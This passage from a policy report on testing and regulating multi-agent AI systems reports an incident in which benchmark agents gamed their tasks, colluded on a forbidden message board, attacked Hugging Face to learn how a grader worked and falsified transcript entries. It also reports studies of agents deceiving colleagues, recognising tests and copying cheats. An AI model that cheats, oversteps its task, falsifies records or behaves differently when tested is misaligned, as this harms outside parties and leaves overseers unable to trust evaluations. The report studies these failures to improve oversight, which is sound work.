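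The benchmark contributed to the incident. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and pooled what they knew. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers.

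The agents also divided up the work. While it was active, one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board, and those who received them often passed work on to others. Some agents persuaded others that were running out of budget to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Scoring each agent separately would count these volunteers as failures and leave out what they contributed. METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run.

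Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. This rate may not apply to agents in general, because these agents had already found a forbidden channel and chosen to stay on it, and many were already trying to cheat.

OpenAI had some warning, because agents had used an earlier message board in June and their heavy activity caused an outage on 4 July. The company investigated and moved to a fresh system, which erased the messages. Agents began communicating again within about a day of the restart. The agent that created the main message board did not know that others had already set one up, so the idea did not come from just one unusual agent.

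The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. If they had only had the record of the break-in, they might well have concluded that the agents wanted to steal answers. To check how complete the evidence was, they took 100 random messages and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though many transcripts had small gaps.

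The evidence has other weaknesses:

- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. Those METR found were small experiments, but it could have missed subtler ones.
- There was far too much text for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was one of the models involved in the attack, and it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably.
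- OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information. METR notes where this affected its conclusions.
- The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. It is much better evidence of what the group did than of why the models were inclined to do it.

Tests with small groups could easily miss such an incident. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a test with 50 agents has a 0.5% chance of including one, while a test with 20,000 has an 86% chance. A tester who can't run 20,000 agents could set up a message board in advance and see which agents join it and what they do there. Some agents should get impossible tasks, since such tasks led to much of the cheating. The tester should check beforehand that the agents are isolated from outside systems, and keep the logs where the agents can't alter them.

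### Tracing a failure to one agent

After a failure, investigators usually want to know which agent made the decisive mistake. Researchers define the decisive mistake as the earliest wrong step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. In 2025, Zhang and co-authors tested automated methods for finding these mistakes on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. The best methods named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Naming the agent is easier because a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

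Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. The table compares this method with asking a model to read the whole log, using GLM-5.2 for both. The paper used 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
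|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Read the whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | Read the whole log | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

(The agent scores for Who&When Pro cover only 89 runs, so they are less precise and can be lower than the step scores.)

Even the simple method finds the right step about 70% of the time on the newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, compared with 18% on the older one. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the creators of Who&When Pro inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones, which may explain the higher score. For real incidents, 52.7% is probably the better guide.

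A method that identifies the agent responsible for a failure 72.3% of the time is wrong in more than a quarter of cases. That is accurate enough for deciding which logs to read first, but not for deciding which company's product to restrict. An investigator could test whether a suspected step caused the failure by correcting it and continuing the run from there several times.

Some group failures can't be traced to a single decisive step. Stopping the agent that created the main message board might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since other agents had already found a way to communicate. If 20 hiring systems wrongly reject the same applicant, correcting any one of them would get the applicant an interview, yet under the usual definition, the decisive step would be whichever rejection happened to come first.

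### Reporting incidents that involve several providers

Under Measure 9.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, the provider of a model with systemic risk should record and report facts about a serious incident, including the harm, the chain of events and "the model involved".

This would work reasonably well for the attack on Hugging Face, because both models came from OpenAI. The company could name them and describe how the agents communicated as part of the chain of events. But officials would learn little from the models' names without also knowing the number of agents, the topology and what the agents asked one another to do.

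Reporting is harder when the agents run on models from different providers. For example, one company's agent might misread a supplier's bank details, a second company's agent approve the payment and a third company's agent send it. The provider of the third agent's model may see only a valid instruction and conclude that its model wasn't involved. The AI Office could then receive three incompatible reports, or none. Officials could connect the reports more easily if each provider also listed any outside agents it knew its model had interacted with.

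Correlated failures may go unreported because each one can be too small to count as a serious incident. One wrongly rejected job application looks like an ordinary mistake, and a provider that sees only its own system can't know that 19 other systems rejected the same person. The AI Act's future duty to analyse interactions between AI systems may not help, since these systems never interact.

Public incident databases are useful for finding cases but a poor basis for calculating rates. For example, OECD's *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it reports that no harm had occurred. A regulator that counted entries would mix news stories about possible harm with real failures.

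A regulator could measure correlated failure without waiting for incident reports. It could send the same test cases, such as fictional job applications with known qualifications, to every system in a market and count the suitable applicants that all the systems reject. The regulator would not need the providers' logs, but it would have to change the cases regularly so that developers could not tune their systems to pass.

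## Checking whether a result can be relied on

Suppose the provider of a booking agent sends a regulator a report of 50 simulated warehouse runs in which no agent hoarded unloading slots. A reviewer has to decide how much that is worth. The EU's Code of Practice offers a standard in Appendix 3 and its glossary, where Samwald and colleagues set four demands:

- Internal validity: the result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting.
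- External validity: the result is a good enough guide to behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility: other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.
- Elicitation: the tester brings out the full range of what the model can do and tends to do, under conditions that match its expected use.

The lighter tests that providers run between full assessments don't have to meet this standard, but any reviewer can use it as a checklist. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives more detailed advice on the first three requirements. The glossary's examples of good practice don't cover groups of agents, so the reviewer has to work out how each requirement applies to such groups.

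### Rewording the instructions

Internal validity comes first, because a result that is wrong within the test can't be relied on outside it. The glossary suggests rerunning a test with different prompts. When the test involves several agents, this has to include changing the other agents' prompts too.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates an office in which AI agents assign work on behalf of employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, each refuse to work with Bob, a colleague who has harassed them, and their agents learn this from private messages. One of the two has to work with him. An agent that has to give its reasons can't be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the task without Bob all at once.

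When the agent chairing the discussion had instructions to press for reasons, 30% of Alice's and Carol's agents made false claims. When the chair had neutral instructions, 13% did, although Alice's and Carol's agents had the same instructions in both cases. The share that misled others with true statements was higher under the neutral chair, at 52% compared with 41%, and only about a quarter of the agents avoided deception under either chair. A tester who counted only false claims would wrongly conclude that the neutral chair had made the agents more honest.

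Other changes also had surprising effects. Telling agents never to lie barely changed the rate of false claims (30% without the instruction and 28% with it), while strong confidentiality instructions cut the share of agents that revealed the secret from 71% to 1%. A single sentence had a similarly large effect on cheating in Vaid's experiments. Nobody can tell in advance which sentence will matter, so a report fails this check if it covers only one wording, or if it averages over several and hides large differences between them.

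### Separating interaction from information

An agent that reads a teammate's work could change its behaviour because of the information it gains or because it has a teammate. Vaid tested this with agents working alone. They cheated in 4 of 60 cases without help and in 12 of 60 after seeing code for a working cheat with no author's name. Telling them that the code came from a teammate whose work had passed made no difference. The information alone therefore seems to explain the rise, though the rise could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). In a later experiment, the source mattered somewhat. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, compared with 72 of 84 when the same cheat appeared to be their own earlier attempt.

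A provider that attributes a result to interaction between agents should include a control group that gets the same information without a partner. Without this group, a reviewer can accept the measured failure rate but not the provider's explanation for it.

Controls can also show whether an agent's stated reason is the real one. In another version of the office, Alice's agent could avoid working with Bob by citing a clash with a different meeting, and it did so in 28 of 70 runs. Taraz and colleagues then removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob and ran the scenario 62 more times. Alice and Bob worked together every time, and in 58 runs Alice's agent moved or declined the other meeting, so the clash was evidently an excuse.

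### Errors by model judges

A language model that judges the logs can be consistent and still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The benchmark's scoring may contain mistakes too, so 56.2% isn't quite the judge's accuracy. But a provider that offers a judge's consistency as proof of its accuracy has failed this check.

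The reviewer needs two figures from a sample that people have checked. The catch rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that testers should use a judge's measured errors to correct the result, not just report them next to it. The standard correction is:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

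Suppose a judge flags 5% of runs as collusion. If it flags 20% of runs with collusion and 1% of runs without it, the true collusion rate is (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (0.20 − 0.01), or about 21%. If the false-alarm rate is 3% instead, the true rate is about 12%. With a judge this weak, the corrected rate depends heavily on how accurately the judge's error rates are estimated. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or make only rough adjustments.

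A judge's error rates also change with the agents it evaluates. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), all three judges accepted a larger share of the failed code when it came from stronger coding agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a result only where the human-checked sample covers the agent under test, and otherwise reporting a range. A judge checked only on single agents is probably even less reliable for groups, where the evidence of one deal may be scattered across several agents' logs. If the human-checked sample comes from other agents or another kind of task, the reviewer should ask for a new one.

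Two precautions take little work. Vaid had language-model judges read the code that a program had flagged as cheating and a random 10% of the rest, which can reveal cheats that the program missed. In the first experiment, 22% of the flags were wrong, but after Vaid revised the program, fewer than 1% were wrong in the next six. Some human checks would also have helped. Taraz and colleagues required some of their judges to support each label with an exact quotation, and 495 of 498 quotations matched the logs. Checking quotations against the logs catches invented evidence, but a judge can still misread a genuine quotation.

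### Matching the conditions of use

The Code's elicitation requirement is the easiest to check, because the reviewer can compare the test's settings with the product's. For a group of agents, these include the number of agents, their tools, their budgets, their shared memory and who can contact whom. A test that doesn't let agents send messages can't show whether they would use them to negotiate a cartel. The settings also have to match what a relevant attacker could do, including how many copies of a model they could run.

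Samwald and colleagues require that the testing team have adequate access to the model, including its reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards where appropriate. They suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A provider that gave outside testers only three days and only the finished product would have trouble defending a result that showed no problems.

External validity is harder to check. Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that is greedy in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray, would also be greedy in a complex negotiation over resources. The simulated office is closer to real work than this game, because the agents have an ordinary task and nobody scores them. In the office, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid working with Bob (79%) gave false or misleading reasons.

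Taraz and colleagues deliberately removed most of the honest options. The only other data scientist was busy, and the agents had instructions not to hand the decision back. The 79% rate therefore applies to a hard case, and the rate in ordinary office work could be much lower. All five agents in each run also used the same model, while real employees might use assistants from different companies.

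The glossary suggests documenting how a test differs from real use. The reviewer should also ask in which direction each difference would bias the result. If the warehouse test used four copies of one provider's agent, it may have missed conflicts with competitors' agents. A report fails this check if it doesn't name the other agents in the test. A provider could strengthen its evidence by comparing test results with records from real use, but Li, Fung and colleagues found no comparison with incident data for the safety benchmarks in their catalogue.

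### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real seems at stake. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately underperforming on it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of three developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

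These scores show that models can recognise tests when asked. To find out whether they do so unprompted, researchers look for remarks about being tested in the models' written reasoning. This gives a minimum rate, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Taraz and colleagues measured such remarks in groups. In 70 runs with five agents each, 90 of the 350 agents (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as artificial. The rate ranged from 2% for Kimi K3 to 74% for one of two DeepSeek models. The two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 cases, and the rate for the other five models was 7.6%. Even 7.6% could matter in a group, because if five agents each had that chance of suspecting a test, independently of one another, at least one would do so in about a third of runs and could tell the others.

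Counting these remarks is harder in groups. A judge initially flagged 140 agents, but many of the remarks were accurate, such as an agent noting that it was Dan's agent. A second check reduced the number of flagged agents to 90.

Suspecting a test did not have a large effect on whether agents deceived others in the office. Of Alice's and Carol's agents, 83% of those that suspected a test deceived others, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness of one. Most of this gap arose because the suspicious agents mainly ran on the DeepSeek models. Only 41 agents were suspicious, so a modest effect remains possible. The analysis also compares each agent's suspicion only with its own behaviour, so it can't show whether one agent's suspicion influenced its teammates. It covers only models with downloadable weights, because the full reasoning of closed models isn't public. A regulator could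 ask providers of closed models to run the same analysis internally.

The reviewer should compare how often agents mention tests during the evaluation and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, makes this comparison. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. A much higher rate in the evaluation is a bad sign, but a low rate doesn't prove that the agents didn't notice they were being tested.

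Testers can't remove every clue that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the test environment from clues in the task itself. Clues in the task may be unavoidable because models rarely meet some dangerous situations in real use. For other clues, *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests resemble deployment, limiting what models learn about tests during training, and directly suppressing models' awareness of being tested. Agents can also suspect a test when there is none. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK report of agents that kept reasoning they might be in a simulation while they acted on the real internet.

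### Repeating the result

An unchanged agent gives different results from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 runs and finds that scores from a single run through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output predictable. If a provider claims that an update cut failures by three percentage points but ran each version only once, the reviewer should treat the improvement as unproven. Results for groups of agents may vary more, because one agent's chance decision becomes another agent's input.

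A developer may also update a model without changing its name. Vaid recorded the exact version of each OpenAI model, and a report that gives only a product name fails this check. A change becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. If four haulage companies each use an agent with an independent one-in-three chance of being updated in a given month, the chance that none changes is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. To detect changes, testers can rerun a small set of fixed tasks before each session. A shift in the results larger than the usual variation suggests that at least one agent has changed.

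Agents that keep memories can change even when nobody updates them, so a tester has to save their memories at the start of a test and restore them before each repeat. But an exact repeat shows how the agents behaved at the time of the original test. If they have since worked together in a warehouse for six months, for example, the reviewer should also ask for runs that start from a copy of their current memories.

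Under the Code, a provider can show reproducibility by having independent testers repeat the work, or by giving the AI Office the data, code and documentation. It must keep its documentation for at least ten years, but nobody can rerun the test if the model is no longer available. Even published research often omits basic details, such as the number of tasks or tools. In the catalogue by Li, Fung and colleagues, 26 of 45 entries lacked at least one such detail.

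### When benchmarks disagree

A result can pass all these checks and still be weak evidence about a different risk. In May 2026, Li, Fung and colleagues published a comparison of twelve models on four safety benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether hidden instructions can hijack them, and ODCV-Bench tests whether they break constraints to meet a target.

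The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement at all. To calculate it, add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, the safest model has a very low total and the least safe a very high one. If they don't, the totals are close together. For m rankings of n models without ties:

W = 12 × S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. One model could not complete AgentHarm, so the calculation covers 11 models. Their average total is 24, and S would be 1,760 if all four rankings were identical.

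The result was W = 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would have an average W of 0.25 (1 ÷ 4) and would agree at least as well as these benchmarks 94% of the time. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 11 models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranks them. This weakens the comparison but doesn't explain the lack of agreement. Recalculating W from the published, rounded scores with a correction for ties gives about 0.19 with or without InjecAgent, still below the average for random rankings.

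The benchmarks can have low agreement and still be good, because they measure different risks. For example, an agent that refuses harmful requests may still obey a hidden instruction. Within AgentDojo, four of the five work settings ranked the models similarly.

None of the four benchmarks covers multi-agent risk, so the result is only a warning by analogy about groups of agents. The reviewer should ask for every relevant test that the provider ran, and object if the provider uses a score for one risk as evidence about another.

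### What a flawed test can still show

Few multi-agent tests would pass every check, but a flawed test can still reveal a failure. If the logs show two booking agents agreeing to keep a third company out, the agents can do this under the test conditions, even if the warehouse is unrealistic. Fifty runs without such an agreement are much weaker evidence of safety. Reid and colleagues warn against treating a lack of observed failures as evidence that there are none, especially when failures are rare.

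Suppose 20% of booking systems hoard slots in real use, and a weak test catches 30% of those while wrongly failing 2% of the others. If a system fails the test, the probability that it hoards rises from 20% to 79%. If it passes, the probability falls only to 15%. A failure is this informative only because the test rarely fails sound systems. If it wrongly failed 20% of them, a failure would raise the probability to just 27%.

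The reviewer should therefore ask how each flaw affects each kind of result:

| Flaw | If the test finds a failure | If the test finds none |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misses many failures | The failure stands if people confirm it | The result means little |
| The agents had fewer tools than in real use | The failure is still credible | They may have lacked the means to do harm |
| The agents recognised the test | They may have thought nothing real was at stake | They may have behaved unusually well |
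| The test was harsher than real use | The failure may be rare in practice | The result is fairly reassuring |
| The model or its memories have since changed | The failure may have disappeared | The result may be out of date |

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) similarly argues that evidence from tests that models recognise can still be useful, but that testers have to narrow the claims they base on it. For example, the booking agent's provider could fairly claim that four copies of its agent, with no memory of earlier days, did not hoard in 50 simulated runs, but could not yet make the broader claim that its agent doesn't hoard.

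## Turning test results into regulatory decisions

A regulator that accepts a test result still has to decide what to do about it. This takes five steps: stating the claim, listing the conditions that the tester did and did not cover, working out how much risk could remain, comparing that risk with a limit, and choosing a response.

In this invented example, a company sells an AI agent that orders medicines for hospital pharmacies. The agent deals with suppliers' agents, which often offer a substitute when a product is unavailable. Some orders forbid substitutes, for instance because a patient is allergic to the usual alternative. The company simulated 60 restricted orders, each from a fresh start, and its agent never accepted a substitute. The company expects hospitals to place 1,000 restricted orders a day.

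### The claim and its conditions

A usable claim about an agent specifies its version, the agents it deals with, the failure and the rate, for example, "Version 2.1, dealing with one supplier's agent built on either of two named models, accepts a forbidden substitute in less than 5% of orders." "The agent handles restrictions safely" is too vague to check. If the worry is misuse, the claim should also describe the attacker. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the limits of testing models before release, observes that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do at all.

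The company should then list what its tests left out. Here that includes shortages, orders that pass through a wholesaler's agent, suppliers' agents that push hard for a sale, and agents that remember earlier orders. Nugteren proposes requiring providers to state where they have done no multi-agent testing. This would take them almost no effort, and it would keep officials from mistaking a lack of results for a good result.

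The claim should specify the topology as well as the model. Mazumder and colleagues found that topology explained 7–40% of the variation in whether a piece of information survived a series of hand-offs, about as much as the choice of model did, although the tasks also differed. Results from sixty direct orders are therefore weak evidence about orders that go through a wholesaler.

### The risk that remains

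If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no failures in 60 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. A two-sided interval would reach 6%, but only the upper end matters here. At 1,000 orders a day, the company's perfect score is compatible with up to about 50 forbidden substitutes daily.

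The true number may be below 50, or even zero, but 60 runs can't distinguish a perfect agent from a slightly faulty one. An agent that failed in 0.1% of orders, or about once a day, would still complete all 60 runs without a failure 94% of the time.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the company had simulated six days with ten orders each, and a misunderstanding early in any day would have affected all of that day's orders. It would then have six independent results instead of 60, and the bound would be 39%.

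Finally, the bound covers only orders like the ones in the test. If hospitals place another 100 restricted orders a day during shortages, all of them could fail as far as the test shows. The regulator can then conclude only that no more than about 150 of the 1,100 orders will go wrong.

### Setting a limit

It makes sense to start from the acceptable level of harm and work back to a failure rate. Suppose pharmacists catch nine out of ten wrong medicines on delivery, and the regulator will accept them missing at most one every ten days. The agent may then fail once a day, or on 0.1% of its 1,000 daily orders. The company's upper bound on the failure rate is about 50 times that limit.

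A rule that caps the failure rate without accounting for volume would work badly. A 0.1% cap would allow 1,000 failures a day in a product that handled a million orders a day.

Regulators will find few numerical thresholds they can adopt. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* introduces a September 2026 memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI. It gives no numerical limit but lists five areas for action: identifying agents, evaluating them, monitoring them, reporting incidents, and giving companies incentives to behave responsibly.

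### Choosing a response

The regulator could ask for more runs. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. At the price of the larger coding tasks in *ORBIT*, these would cost about $2,450 and take 150 hours of machine time, so there is little reason to accept only 60. A company that wants to allow for one failure has to plan about 4,750 runs from the start. But more runs reduce only the uncertainty from chance. Three thousand orders with full warehouses would not help answer the question about shortages, so the regulator should ask for runs with shortages first.

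It could instead limit the use. If at most 5% of restricted orders fail, a cap of 20 a day would keep failures to an average of about one a day or fewer. The agent could also hand every order during a shortage to a pharmacist. Collecting 3,000 orders would take 150 days at that pace, but they would involve the suppliers' real agents, which makes them better evidence than simulated orders if someone checks every one.

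Monitoring is the third option. Pharmacists who rechecked 50 restricted orders a day would have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure within a week if the agent failed 1% of the time, but only a 30% chance if it failed 0.1% of the time. Rechecking a sample would therefore expose an agent that fails often, but it could not enforce the limit.

The pharmacists need testing too, because the agent's permitted failure rate of 0.1% depends on their catching nine errors in ten. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the work that people approve and counting how many they catch. If the pharmacists caught only half, the permitted rate would fall to 0.02%, and the company would need about 15,000 runs.

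Whatever the regulator chooses, the decision should lapse when the tested conditions change, for example when the company switches to a new model. This is harder to apply to agents that learn as they work, because they change gradually. Nugteren points out that the EU's AI Act treats a "substantial modification" as a single event, and asks for guidance on when gradual learning amounts to one. Until that guidance exists, the regulator could require a new test every few months.

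### What present tests can support

How good a test has to be depends on what happens to a company that fails it, or passes.

| Use of the result | What the evidence has to show | Can present tests show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The failure is possible | Yes |
| Duty to disclose | What the provider tested and found | Yes |
| Trigger for closer review | The failure is likely enough to justify a review | For some failures |
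| Condition of release | The risk in real use is below a limit | Rarely |

One confirmed failure is enough for an early warning, because a mistaken warning wastes only some of an official's time. For example, the test in which vending-machine agents proposed price-fixing to one another does not show how often agents do this, but it gave competition authorities a good reason to look into it.

Regulators could require companies to disclose test results without an agreed threshold, as long as the companies describe their method honestly. Good figures to start with would be how often an agent cheats with and without a cheating teammate. Companies might stop running tests that could embarrass them, so the duty to disclose should include Nugteren's explicit statement about missing tests.

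The weak test for hoarding in the previous section would be a good trigger for a review, because most systems that fail it do hoard. But it would be a poor condition of release, because the 70% of hoarding systems it misses would get approval.

Current tests are reasonable triggers for regulatory action when they score something that can be counted or measured, such as a copied cheat, a leaked record or a price. They are much less suitable for collusion that a language model has to recognise from the tone of a conversation, because the model's errors can be larger than the effect being measured.

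For now, regulators who make tests a condition of release should use them mainly to hold products back. A confirmed and serious failure can justify delaying a release until the company has fixed the problem. A clean result can justify a release only when one company controls all the agents, the harm shows up in the logs, the test closely matches the intended use and there are enough runs. The pharmacy agent would not qualify, because suppliers run the other half of the system.

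A pass mark based on a single overall score would be particularly poor, because an agent that leaks patients' records could still pass by relaying messages well.

Companies' own risk assessors have run into a similar problem. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors expect a complete list of what a system will do, and no such list exists for a general-purpose agent. They raise the alternative of treating an agent more like an apprentice, gradually giving it more responsibility based on its record at work. They add that nobody can hold an AI answerable as they would an employee, so a person or company would have to answer for its mistakes. The cap of 20 orders a day applies the same idea and looks more workable than a single examination before release.

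### Who should run the tests

Nugteren would divide responsibility according to what each company can observe. Model providers would document how their models behave in competition and cooperation. System providers and deployers, who know which other agents theirs will interact with, would do most of the testing in their own environments. Where interaction between agents is foreseeable, the tests would cover competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different goals.

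Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that a company whose system is far more capable than the underlying model is best placed to take some responsibility for the added risk. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from sharing that responsibility, but the argument is sound because a model's developer can't anticipate everything that other companies will build with it.

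However, a hospital may see a risk without being able to test for it. It knows its suppliers but probably employs nobody who could design a test with several agents. The agent's provider could more realistically build and run the test, using settings and past orders that the hospital supplies. Nugteren also suggests templates that buyers could use to specify what they need, such as logs and a way to identify each agent, before they sign a contract. Hospitals could then refuse to buy from a provider that offered neither.

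Reid and colleagues' Australian framework of August 2026 is useful here because it addresses who has the power to act. The table gives the framework's names for the three settings, or tiers, described in the first section, and the last column shows what a regulator could reasonably request in each.

| Tier | Example | Who can test the whole group | Reasonable request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One insurer's claims-processing agents | The company | Tests of the complete system, with deliberate faults |
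| Federated governance | Competing sellers' agents in a marketplace | The participants together | Joint tests as a condition of entry |
| Open environment | An agent that deals with strangers online | Nobody | Narrow permissions and simulated attacks |

Reid and colleagues propose that testers deliberately introduce a fault and measure whether a group of agents stops it from spreading, makes it worse or recovers from it. They also propose sharing the results of joint tests with all participants. In open environments, a company can limit what its agent can do or prepare it to treat every unknown party as a possible attacker.

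Companies can easily put themselves in the wrong tier. A company might treat its customer-service agent as a case of singular governance, overlooking that a customer can send their own agent to request a refund. Regulators should therefore ask who or what could interact with the agent, not only whom the company expected.

Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations in the framework, and it does not commit the Australian government to anything. They describe joint testing as a rule that participants could adopt. Nugteren goes further and wants the European Commission to require interaction tests wherever agents will foreseeably meet, including tests in sandboxes shared by several providers. Nugteren would run pilots before writing the standards. That order seems right, since a detailed standard written now would mostly be based on guesses about what makes a good shared sandbox.

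### Outside assessors

Companies have an interest in the results of their own tests, but until recently outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer embedded evaluators itself. But the facts support it, because most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released.

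Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

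Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR was allowed to disclose this. A regulator reading the public version would have to rely on METR's judgement without being able to check it, and should ask for the full version before basing a decision on it.

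OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessors have narrower access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI under agreed limits, which the team may explain publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

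Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible if publication would help attackers, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict a model would need to hear about the problems immediately.

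### Testing across companies

METR comes closest to being able to test several companies' agents together. It works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But the pilot assessed the risks of agents used inside each company and did not test the four companies' agents together.

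The new programmes also have other priorities. Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned and under control, and Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Either project could find problems between agents, but neither is designed to test how OpenAI's agents treat a competitor's agents.

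Testing released models requires no special access. Andon Labs had agents from three developers compete in its vending-machine simulation, and a regulator could already commission a similar test. But outsiders can't get unreleased models, the instructions and tools that companies have added to their own agents, or the logs from both sides of a real interaction.

An assessor with access to two developers could fill part of this gap if both agreed. Neither would have to hand over its model, because each could run its own model on its own computers and exchange only messages with the other through a neutral server. But each of the new agreements is between assessors and a single company, so a joint test would need a further agreement.

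The same problem arises after an incident. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. If a hospital received the wrong medicine partly because of the model and partly because of how the pharmacy company had set it up, the AI Office would receive one part of the explanation and a national authority the other. Nugteren proposes rules on when companies must investigate together and what they must share, and would begin with voluntary pilots on what to publish afterwards.

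Investigators could then combine the companies' logs, but only if they could tell which agent was which. Nugteren therefore wants agents to carry identifiers that others can verify. Reid and colleagues would also have each company cryptographically sign the record of what its own agents did. A signature prevents the company from later disowning the record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

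Nugteren would also let users, researchers and civil society groups report suspected incidents if they can substantiate them. A pharmacists' association, for example, might hear about the same forbidden substitute from ten hospitals that use three different ordering agents.

### Objections

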